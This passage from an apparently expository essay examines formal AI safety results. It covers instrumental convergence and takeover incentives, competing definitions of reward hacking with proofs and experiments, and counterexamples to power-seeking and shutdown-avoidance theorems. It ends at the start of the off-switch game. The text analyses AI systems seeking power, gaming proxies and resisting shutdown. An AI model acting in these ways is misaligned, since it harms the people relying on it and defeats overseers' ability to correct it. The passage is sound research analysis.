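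Tarsney replies that the results aren't true merely by definition, because his definitions don't mention the agent's ends. He concedes that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary but thinks they are informative, partly because they bear on what an agent will give up for power. If one position has more power than another by interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance of reaching the more powerful position.

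Second, the results cover several of the more specific goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so the information never takes a lottery away.

Tarsney answers the objection about wording, but he acknowledges that the applications depend on idealisations. A machine that survives and does nothing brings about a slightly different outcome from a machine that no longer exists. If we describe outcomes finely enough to distinguish the two, as in Gallow's grand worlds, survival no longer offers every outcome that destruction does. Gallow also points out that a larger menu takes longer to choose from and can make others resentful. If we count these drawbacks as part of the outcomes,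 the larger menu may no longer include the smaller one.

Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely, if ever, face two positions that inclusion or interiority can rank. He compares his results to theorems about infinitely repeated games, which are informative even though nobody plays such games. The comparison seems fair, as long as the real choice is close enough to the idealised one.

### Absolute and near-absolute power

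The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain nearly unlimited power. An agent has absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. It can then get its favourite outcome, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no better option than absolute power. Expected utility changes gradually as the probabilities change, so Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

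Even if absolute power would be useful to an agent, the agent won't necessarily try to get it. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent can expect 0.9 by living peacefully, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it can expect only 0.2, a chance slightly above 20% is enough. An agent that is easy to please therefore has less reason to take the risk than one that is hard to please. Tarsney also thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power often requires sacrifices.

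An agent might also have an aversion to power-seeking itself. If agents can have this aversion, Tarsney thinks no ranking can be absolutely convergent. He suggests that the weaker grades of convergence might still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. Thorstad's objection about designers applies here too, since designers will try to train in the aversion, not the attraction. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as close to random.

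Power in Tarsney's sense does not always come at somebody else's expense. He imagines a group ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would limit another's. An argument from near-absolute power to catastrophic goal pursuit therefore needs the further premise that the agent will want things people would try to prevent.

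## Two definitions of reward hacking and the results each yields

Definitions matter just as much for reward hacking, a concept that comes from engineering. Informally, it means scoring well on a stand-in measure, or *proxy*, while doing badly at the real aim. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into those caused by flawed scoring rules and those caused by bugs in the training environment, though the boundary is fuzzy.

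Researchers have formally defined reward hacking in at least two ways. Almost no proxy is safe under one definition, but under the other an engineer can sometimes prove that optimising a proxy will do some good.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare how two reward functions rank policies. Write J₁(π) for the total discounted reward that policy π can expect under the first reward function, and J₂(π) for the same total under the second. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

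J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the pair is unhackable. When one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it leads by at least one room, and the kitchen can at most cancel that lead, so the owner never values the lower-scoring set more.

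That changes if the robot can act at random. It could clean only the kitchen, or it could toss a coin and clean only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The owner prefers the first option (1 against 0.5), but the second scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0).

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set contains every policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if it is *trivial* or *equivalent*. A pair is trivial if one reward function gives all policies the same value, and equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order.

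The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of its discounted visit counts. If we plot each policy as a point with its visit counts as coordinates, every non-trivial reward function increases fastest in one direction, which is the same at every point. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. For example, if a robot cleans each room half the time, raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 adds 0.1 to the proxy and subtracts 0.1 from the true reward. The argument works whenever the allowed set contains a policy from which a small step in any direction stays within the set. It therefore also works if we allow only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

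The paper's abstract leaves out the equivalent pairs and states that one of the two reward functions must be constant. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats this version without mentioning the set of policies, and adds that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy. A proxy that doubles the true reward is a counterexample.

### Finite sets, and a missing condition

With finitely many policies, the small step may not lead to another policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually turn the reward function into its own negative, which reverses every preference. Each preference must become a tie before it reverses, so they stop at the first tie, where one distinction has disappeared but no preference has reversed.

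As originally stated, the theorem requires only that the set contain at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the set contains exactly two policies and the true reward favours the first. Any other reward function either favours the first too (equivalent), favours the second (hackable), or is indifferent (trivial). The proof fails because the first tie is between the only two policies, which makes the reward function trivial. The same problem arises with more policies if their visit counts all lie on one straight line, so the corrected theorem excludes that case. This small restriction rarely matters in practice.

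### Proxies that worked until somebody optimised them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the first definition too restrictive because almost no proxy that engineers use would pass. They want a definition that excludes measures that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and that specifies how bad the outcome has to be before it counts as hacking.

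One definition of reward hacking uses a *base policy*. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if some optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do. But when the researchers optimised for speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

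Laidlaw and colleagues describe reward hacking as a breakdown of the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, but their formal definition requires only that the true reward fall below that of the base policy.

### A case where the definitions disagree

Suppose a robot can spend its time idling, hiding clutter in cupboards, or washing the floors. Its owner cares how clean the house is, but the proxy is a score from a camera. Idling earns 0 on both measures. Under the base policy, the robot splits its time equally between the three.

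| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy (a third of the time on each) | 3 | 3 |
| Always hide clutter | 2 | 4 |
| Always wash floors | 7 | 5 |

This pair is hackable under the first definition, because switching from the base policy to hiding clutter raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. It isn't hackable under the second definition. The two rewards have a correlation of about 0.84 under the base policy, and the best policy for the proxy is to wash floors, which more than doubles the true reward.

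Apart from ties, the two definitions can disagree only when a case is reward hacking under the first but not under the second. If optimising the proxy leads to a policy that is worse than the base policy, those two policies are enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable under the first definition.

Whether the camera score is harmless depends on where training stops. A robot that learns by trial and error might discover the cupboards first and never get to the floors. Laidlaw and colleagues could still call this reward hacking, because they apply the term to any policy "optimized for" the proxy, but they would not call the proxy itself hackable. Skalse and colleagues chose a stricter definition partly because training often ends at policies that aren't optimal, and nobody can reliably predict which ones.

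### A guarantee from the second definition

The second definition makes it possible to prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the base policy. The limit depends on how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. To measure this, Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each combination of state and action, we take the difference between the two policies' discounted shares of time there, square it, and divide by the base policy's share. The sum of these is χ². The bound is then

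true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does.

For the robot, always washing floors and always hiding clutter both have a χ² of 2. In the original units, the bound guarantees that washing floors gains at least 0.55, and the actual gain is 4. The bound allows hiding clutter to lose up to 1.08, and the actual loss is 1. So an engineer who knew the correlation and the spread of both rewards, but could observe only the proxy gains, would have a reason to accept washing floors but no assurance about hiding clutter.

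Laidlaw and colleagues recommend maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². In this case, the policy with the best guarantee spends about 61% of its time washing floors and 39% hiding clutter, for a true reward of about 5. That is better than the base policy's 3 but well short of the possible 7.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never guarantees a gain above zero. Keeping the base policy always has a guaranteed gain of exactly zero, so maximising the bound never leads to reward hacking, though it may lead to no improvement.

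The right size for the penalty depends on r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. For a proxy learned from data, r is at least 0.9 if the proxy's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance. But estimating that error still takes trustworthy judgements of the true reward.

### Penalising behaviour instead of actions

Developers already use a similar penalty when they train language models on a reward model learned from human preferences. They usually penalise the KL divergence, another measure of difference, between the trained model's choice of actions and the original model's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising differences in action choices can't guarantee an improvement in general, however one scales the penalty. In their simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the choice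 of actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states a policy reaches would reflect this change in glucose.

For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The only choice left is between KL and χ², which penalises very unusual responses much more heavily than KL does.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

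| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every case, optimising without a penalty did worse than the base policy, and optimising with the recommended penalty did better. The recommended penalty's advantage over a KL penalty on actions was large in the blood glucose and tomato tasks, but in the chatbot task it was smaller than the variation between runs.

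These results use the best penalty strength in each case. Choosing it requires the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. However, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that their penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. In the pandemic simulation, training directly on the true reward reached −2.65, so the best policy trained with any penalty (−10.24) achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers found that it could be hacked too.

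### What the base policy assumes

Suppose the cleaning robot can also hold a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera, which earns a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 12. The original base policy never does this, so the correlation under that policy is still 0.84. The best policy for the proxy is now to hold up the photograph all day, so the proxy is correctly classed as hackable.

If the base policy instead spends a quarter of its time on each of the four activities, the correlation falls to about −0.09. The camera score then no longer qualifies as a proxy, so the definition doesn't count it as hackable, even though optimising it produces the same behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues could answer that nobody who had watched such a robot would choose this score. That reply is reasonable, but it means the definition depends on what designers had in mind as well as on the two reward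 functions.

The base policy also sets the standard for harm. If it idles 90% of the time and splits the rest between cupboards and floors, its true reward is 0.45, and a robot that only hides clutter counts as an improvement. If it always idles, the rewards don't vary, so the correlation is undefined. The definition therefore works best where there is already an acceptable way of doing the task, such as ordinary human driving. It is less useful for a system meant to do things that nobody has done before, and the bound doesn't cover new behaviour at all.

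### Later proposals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of some state and action where the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward. This doesn't fit the informal idea well, because a proxy that adds 100 to the true reward everywhere would count as reward hacking, even though it ranks every policy correctly and is harmless under both older definitions.

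Other work builds on the correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against every proxy sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than a single one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that optimising a repaired reward function never produces a policy worse than the reference policy, as the second definition requires.

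Another option is to keep the first definition but ignore small reversals, as Skalse and colleagues suggested. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes this approach to a related problem, where the reward is correct but the agent's model of its environment is wrong. Under the strict definition, the result is as negative as before. The relaxed version counts a reversal only if it exceeds some ε under both the real environment and the model. If the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists when the discount factor γ satisfies 1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ). With γ at 0.9 and δ at 0.001, this rules out reversals larger than about 0.1, when the highest possible discounted total is 10.

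### Choosing without begging the question

The strict definition suits someone who must approve a proxy before knowing how training will go, because an unhackable proxy is safe wherever training stops. Finding that a proxy is hackable is much less informative. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from a pair's hackability whether the resulting policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion needs a further premise about which policies training is likely to find.

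The second definition suits an engineer with a working system who wants to improve it without making it worse.

By Carnap's criteria, the second definition is closer to ordinary usage, and both are fruitful because they allow theorems. But a critic can't reject the first merely because almost every proxy fails it, since almost every proxy might be unsafe. A critic also can't reject the second merely because it passes some pairs that the first classifies as hackable.

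A fairer test is to agree on some cases beforehand and see which definition classifies them correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues did part of this by showing that their definition covers five examples of reward hacking. Optimisation went wrong in all five, so they don't test whether the definition also excludes proxies that work. An earlier study by Pan and others may provide suitable cases. According to Skalse and colleagues, it optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings, and reward hacking occurred in only five. The strict definition would presumably count all nine as hackable, so the four harmless settings would test whether the second definition does better.

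## Counterexamples and the restrictions they force

A counterexample can refute a theorem, a step in its proof, or only what people have taken the theorem to mean. The first two kinds appear in Lakatos's classroom, and most counterexamples to the power-seeking theorems are of the third kind. A 2025 dispute about how AI systems represent concepts provides one example of a false theorem and another of a faulty proof.

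### Turner's early correction

By the end of 2019, Turner had narrowed his claims in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with how he had interpreted one of his results.

An action can lead to more power and still be a detour for most goals, as in the environment with two actions described earlier. Shah gave the example of a trade school that leaves every career open, although going straight to college is better for most goals. Turner wrote that this example rules out any theorem saying that agents seek out whichever future states have the most power.

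He also withdrew a claim about his last theorem. Under that theorem, if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much to an agent's power as another, it must be at least K times as likely to be optimal. A path's contribution is the probability that it is optimal multiplied by the average reward it yields when it is. So although the theorem looks like a way to predict behaviour from power, the contributions it compares already depend on how likely the paths are to be optimal.

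In the two-door example, if the values of the three outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of the three averages 3/4. The left door is best a third of the time, so it contributes 1/4 to that average, and the right door contributes 1/2. These contributions imply that the right door is at least as likely to be best as the left, but calculating them already required knowing how likely each door was to be best. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological" and softened the language of his earlier post, but added that he knew of no error in any of the proofs. The later options theorem avoids this circularity because its condition concerns which futures are available, which can be checked without knowing which of them is optimal.

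### Randomness, cycles and reversible actions

A critic in an online discussion later listed situations the published theorems generally don't cover: environments that involve chance, some environments with cycles, and states from which the agent can take a reversible action. The critic accepted that the theorems may prove something useful, but complained that readers have to work through about twenty definitions, each building on earlier ones, to find out what it is, and that informal summaries made the results look more impressive.

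The conclusion can still hold when one of these limits is broken. Suppose the machine in front of the two doors can also step onto a porch and come back. It can now reach everything behind both doors by first stepping onto the porch, an action other than the two we are comparing, and the options theorem doesn't allow this. But for a patient machine, swapping the values of x and y still turns every case that favours the left door into one that favours the right, so we can prove the same majority directly.

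A little randomness causes a bigger problem. Suppose the machine can choose between y and z in the right-hand room, but 1% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. As with the coin toss, the theorem doesn't apply. With the values 3, 2 and 0, the right door is still better in four of the six assignments. With 3, 2.99 and 0, it is better in only two, because when x is worth 2.99, the most the machine can expect on the right is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. The right door is therefore better in a majority of assignments for many sets of values, but the definition of "most" requires this for every set.

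Cycles cause difficulty for the theorems when only the action with fewer options leads to a cycle of a certain length. Cycles alone aren't enough, since both rooms in the eight-state environment contain one.

| Place | Where the robot can go next |
|---|---|
| Crossroads | charging bay, gate |
| Charging bay | charging bay |
| Gate | post A, post C |
| Post A | post B |
| Post B | post A |
| Post C | post D |
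| Post D | post C |

The robot can stay in the charging bay forever, or go through the gate and choose one of two patrol routes, where it must keep walking between two posts. If it cares about its average reward over unlimited time, the bay is worth its own value and a route is worth the average of its two posts' values. As with the two doors, we give values only to the places where the robot can end up, which here are the bay and the four posts. Suppose these values are 10, 10, 9, 0 and 0.

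There are 30 distinct ways to assign them. If the bay gets a 10, which happens in 12 of them, the robot goes there, because no route can average more than 9.5. If the bay gets the 9, which happens in six, the robot prefers a route only in the two cases where both 10s are on the same one. If the bay gets a 0, which happens in the other 12, the robot goes on patrol. So the robot chooses the bay in 16 cases and patrol in 14, although the bay offers one option and the gate offers two.

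This example refutes the looser statement that most goals favour the side with more options. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the copy the theorem requires doesn't exist here. No relabelling turns standing still into walking back and forth.

Turner concedes that a randomly generated environment is unlikely to meet his conditions, but says the results are easy to apply to many of the structured environments researchers use, such as Pac-Man. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he had already written that a reasonable reader can see why power-seeking doesn't go away just because some cycles aren't states where the agent stays put. The patrol example gives him some support. With one 10 and four 0s, the gate is better in four cases out of five, and only a fairly special set of values reverses the majority. But this is an argument that the tendency is common, which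 is weaker than what the theorems establish where they apply.

### Rewards that depend on features

The permutation argument also assumes that if designers might specify one reward function, they might also specify any rearrangement of it, which Turner himself called unrealistic. People reward a system for things they can observe, such as points scored or a solved Rubik's cube. Most rearrangements of such a reward would follow no simple rule in assigning high and low values to states.

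He therefore considered rewards that depend only on certain *features* of a state. Each feature has a weight, and a state's reward is the weighted sum of its features. We then permute the weights instead of the states' rewards.

Sometimes this strengthens the result. In one of his gridworlds, going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three. The original theorem guarantees that at least half of the permutations favour going right. Suppose the reward depends only on the shape drawn on the agent's square, and the left side has only triangles while the right side has a circle and a star. Then, whatever weights the reward gives the three shapes, going right is best for at least two thirds of the permutations of those weights.

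But in another gridworld the symmetry disappears. The features are the agent's coordinates. Going left takes it to (−1, 0) and then to (−1, −1), where it stays. Going right takes it to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), where it stays. Suppose the weights are −1 for the first coordinate and −2 for the second. The left-hand end point is then worth 3 and the right-hand one −3. Swapping the weights doesn't change these values, so the agent goes left under every permutation. Adding any number of squares on the right wouldn't change this as long as their coordinates were positive, because they would all have negative values under either permutation.

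Turner gives a less artificial example from the strategy game StarCraft II. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the resources a player holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a well-trained agent gathers that resource, and Turner expects it to seek power to do so. If every weight is negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, after which it has no incentive to avoid losing. Permuting the weights never turns one case into the other, so counting permutations can't show which case is more likely. That depends on whether designers are likely to reward holding resources, which they usually are.

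Turner expected the ways people specify objectives to be flexible enough for his results to hold in the appropriate situations. He may be right, but anyone applying the theorem now has to list the plausible features and weights for the system and check that the necessary swaps stay within that list.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's counterexample keeps the theorem unchanged but replaces the shutdown state in the eight-state environment with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each of these states stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

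If the agent can also stay where it is, three such states are enough to contain a copy of either room. By the options theorem, entering Dreamland is then optimal under at least as many permutations of any reward function as entering the room, at every discount rate. A larger network produces a much larger majority for a patient agent. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states, and the two rooms have four states between them besides their entrances. In 96% of the permutations, the highest reward among these 100 states is in Dreamland, so the agent does best to go there and stay. By the reasoning that led from the original theorem to shutdown avoidance, most agents will enter Dreamland.

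Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options, both costly:

- They can accept the conclusion. The danger is then easy to remove, because we only have to teach artificial agents about Dreamland. An argument for existential risk needs a threat that lasts longer than that.
- They can say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all the sheep-counting states about the same. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state either.

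A defender who takes the first option could point out that, with this remedy, most agents would never do any work, because the theorem implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland at the first opportunity, not just when somebody asks the agent to stop. The remedy also assumes that nothing inside Dreamland affects the world outside. A real machine counting sheep is still running, and somebody may want to switch it off. If we add an off state that the agent can enter from Dreamland, most permutations will favour staying in Dreamland, and the original problem returns unless the agent cannot interfere with being switched off.

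Thorstad has more sympathy with the second option, which also gives a defender a better reply. There is good reason to value the sheep-counting states alike, because many goals are about the world outside the machine. Suppose the possible results there are that nothing happens, somebody gets tea, somebody gets coffee, or the floor gets washed. Shutdown and every state in Dreamland lead to nothing happening. If we permute the values of these four results, "nothing happens" ranks highest in a quarter of the permutations, however many states Dreamland contains. The other three quarters therefore favour staying active over both shutdown and Dreamland.

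The defender can escape the dilemma and still use a counting argument, but the conclusion now follows from a list of results that goals might be about, which the defender has to justify, rather than from the shape of the state graph, in which shutdown is one state without an exit. Splitting tea into two kinds would raise the majority, as it did with the two doors. And if the agent's values depend on quantities, as in Turner's gridworld with coordinates, it might dislike all the available results, in which case doing nothing is best under every permutation. Dreamland doesn't show that advanced systems will accept shutdown, but it does show that nobody can use Turner and colleagues' theorem to predict whether they will without first deciding which states an agent would regard as different.

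### A false theorem about natural latents

The dispute about concepts concerns a theorem that turned out to be false. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents that predict the same observations can translate between each other's concepts. A *latent variable* is something an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, somebody who watches 2,000 rolls of a loaded die might explain them by the die's bias. The bias is approximately a *natural latent* for the first thousand rolls and the second thousand, because it meets two conditions:

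- **Mediation.** Once we know the bias, the first thousand rolls tell us almost nothing more about the second thousand.
- **Redundancy.** We can estimate the bias about equally well from either thousand. Once we know one set of rolls, the other adds little about the bias.

Translation matters for alignment because people want to know whether a machine's concepts correspond to theirs. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so the theory needs results about how errors grow.

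Wentworth and Lorell published one such result in 2025 as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose we replace the true bias with one drawn at random, using the probabilities that the first thousand rolls give to each possible bias. The new bias depends only on those rolls, so once we know them, the second thousand add no information about it, and half of the redundancy condition holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other half still holds approximately, with an error of at most 9ε if both original errors were at most ε.

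They measured errors with the KL divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q),

where the sum runs over all possible results. It measures the cost of relying on Q when P is correct.

The proof has three steps. The first replaces the latent variable with one that reveals the original value with some small probability and otherwise reveals nothing. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it seems enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors. The second step approximates the KL divergence for tiny errors by twice the squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities. The third step connects the two distributions being compared through three moves, each with a squared length of at most ε. The total distance is therefore at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

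### How the counterexample turned up

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found the mistake while working through a longer proof that relied on this theorem, partly for practice and partly in the hope of improving its bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, and they spent the next several days making sure it was real.

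The approximation in the second step is accurate only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. The first step shrinks the difference between them, but it scales both down by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. For example, if probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0004 are both multiplied by a very small factor, the KL divergence is about 2.36 times that factor, while the approximation gives 0.75 times it. Making the factor smaller doesn't reduce this relative error.

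Wentworth and Lorell at first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the neglected term is multiplied by a probability that goes to zero. The term does go to zero, but the divergence it is supposed to approximate goes to zero just as fast.

In Lakatos's terms, a mistake like this might have been only a local counterexample, but Gillen and Harwood also gave a global one, a distribution in which the new error is more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. The theorem allows at most 9 times. They and the people who had proposed the theorem then found cases in which the ratio grows without limit, so replacing 9 with a larger number wouldn't have saved the theorem. Some of these cases involve probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹⁰.

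Numerical searches had been misleading. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* reports a search over many distributions in which the new error never exceeded about 8ε, which seemed to confirm the proof and suggested a better bound. Wentworth and Lorell later said that they had seen some apparent counterexamples, in which nearly all the probability was on one outcome, but had attributed them to rounding errors. One of the two critics had thought the same and spent a day looking for the bug in his own program. Rounding errors are a reasonable suspicion with probabilities this small, but trust in the proof probably made the evidence easier to dismiss.

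### The repair, and what it changes

Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They tried several repairs. Lorell numerically refuted one of them, a general conjecture about applying several conditions in sequence, but they proved a special case with help from a language model.

At the end of October 2025, Lorell published a new theorem that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of the distributions P and Q. Its square root is a distance, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The third step of the old proof needed this property, which now holds for errors of any size, so the two earlier steps are unnecessary.

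Call the two original redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and the mediation error ε₃. If we resample from the first set of observations, the first redundancy error becomes zero, and the others satisfy

new redundancy error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²,

new mediation error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)².

If all three original errors equal ε, both limits are 9ε, the same number as in the false theorem. The new result also covers mediation, which the old one didn't.

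It is still a different claim, because "approximately" now means something else. Suppose something happens 1% of the time, and an agent gives it a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the agent's is about 2, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0035. The agent's error is therefore large when measured by KL divergence but almost zero when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but the KL divergence has no upper limit.

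The new measure may be good enough if we only need two agents to agree about what usually happens, but if one agent must rely on the other's concepts in rare and important situations, the cases the measure treats as negligible may be the ones we care about. Lorell wrote that they wanted a more solid justification for their choice of measure and weren't sure whether to use the new one throughout the theory. Admitting this was better than claiming that "approximately" had always referred to the new measure, which would have been monster-barring.

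### The same flaw in the proof of another theorem

Gillen and Harwood had been studying the longer proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists". A latent variable is *deterministic* if either set of observations nearly determines its value. The theorem is that whenever an ordinary natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with comparable errors. Wentworth and Lorell had offered a bounty for a proof and then spent most of four months finding one themselves.

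When the resampling theorem failed, this proof failed with it, but nobody had a counterexample to the conclusion. Gillen spent much of a week looking for one and found none. In the cases he tried, the best deterministic variable never had more than about twice the error of the best ordinary one.

Harwood reported a weaker result that they could prove in the meantime. A copy of the first observation and a constant are always available as simple deterministic candidates. Suppose each observation is a fair coin, and the two coins agree 90% of the time. Copying the first coin leaves a redundancy error of about 0.47 bits, because the second coin doesn't quite determine it. A constant leaves a mediation error of about 0.53 bits, because it explains none of the agreement. The copy is better when the observations are closely related, and the constant is better when they are nearly independent. These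 two candidates limit how bad the best deterministic variable can be, but proving the theorem would also require showing that an ordinary natural latent can't do much better.

According to an editorial note now on the original post, one step was invalid and its authors couldn't repair it, but a new proof followed a year later. The same mistake had therefore made one theorem false and left the other unproved for a year. During that year, the second theorem had only numerical evidence behind it, though anyone who rejected it along with the first when the counterexample appeared would have been wrong.

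### What a machine-checked proof would settle

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Using one would have caught the mistake about resampling, because Wentworth and Lorell would have had to prove that their approximation was valid and couldn't have done so. It would also have caught the missing condition in Skalse and colleagues' theorem about finite sets of policies.

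A proof checker wouldn't have helped with the disputes about power-seeking, because none of them is about whether a step in a proof follows. It would accept Turner's partly tautological theorem, since the theorem is true, and it would accept the options theorem for both the original environment and the one with Dreamland.

Writing a theorem for a checker means translating mathematical prose into a formal language, and the translation can go wrong without warning. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone uses natural numbers for the values of the two doors and defines the machine's gain from choosing the right-hand door as that door's value minus the left-hand door's value. They can then prove that the gain is never negative, even when the left-hand door is worth more. The proof is valid, but only because of how Lean defines subtraction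 on natural numbers. The formal assumptions can also contradict each other. Any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, so the checker will accept a proof of whatever the author hoped to show.

Language models make this translation faster, which makes it easier to skip reading the result. When Lorell published the repaired theorem, one reader had a language model write programs to search for counterexamples. The searches found none, and the reader admitted to not reading the code. One of the programs raises every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value before calculating an error, so it can't properly represent probabilities like the 10⁻⁹⁰ that produced some of the worst counterexamples to the first theorem. This search was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared, though the new theorem has a proof and doesn't depend on the search.

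Some translation errors are easy to find by testing the formal definitions on a case with a known answer. A formal version of the two-door claim should give four assignments in six for the machine that chooses, and should fail for some values when a coin decides. A definition of gain is wrong if it never gives a negative number, even when the left door is better. An example that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other. These tests can confirm that the formal statement matches the intended mathematics, but not that six equally weighted assignments are a good model of the goals a machine might have.

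## The off-switch game: one theorem and its successive exceptions

The power-seeking theorems support a worry about advanced AI. The best-known reassuring theorem concerns a small game in which a robot wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. Under the theorem's conditions, the robot lets the person switch it off. Critics have since removed these conditions one at a time and found cases where the robot no longer defers to the person.

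The problem comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), who call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without making it try to cause or prevent the press. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that this approach could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, and tries making the robot uncertain about its objective instead.

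### The game and the proof

The robot is considering an action that has some utility U for the human. It wants to maximise her utility but has only a probability distribution over U. She knows U, although she couldn't write down her whole utility function for the robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act.** It bypasses the human, and the result is U.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is 0.
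- **Defer.** It tells the human what it would like to do and waits. If she allows the action, the result is U, and if she switches the robot off, the result is 0.

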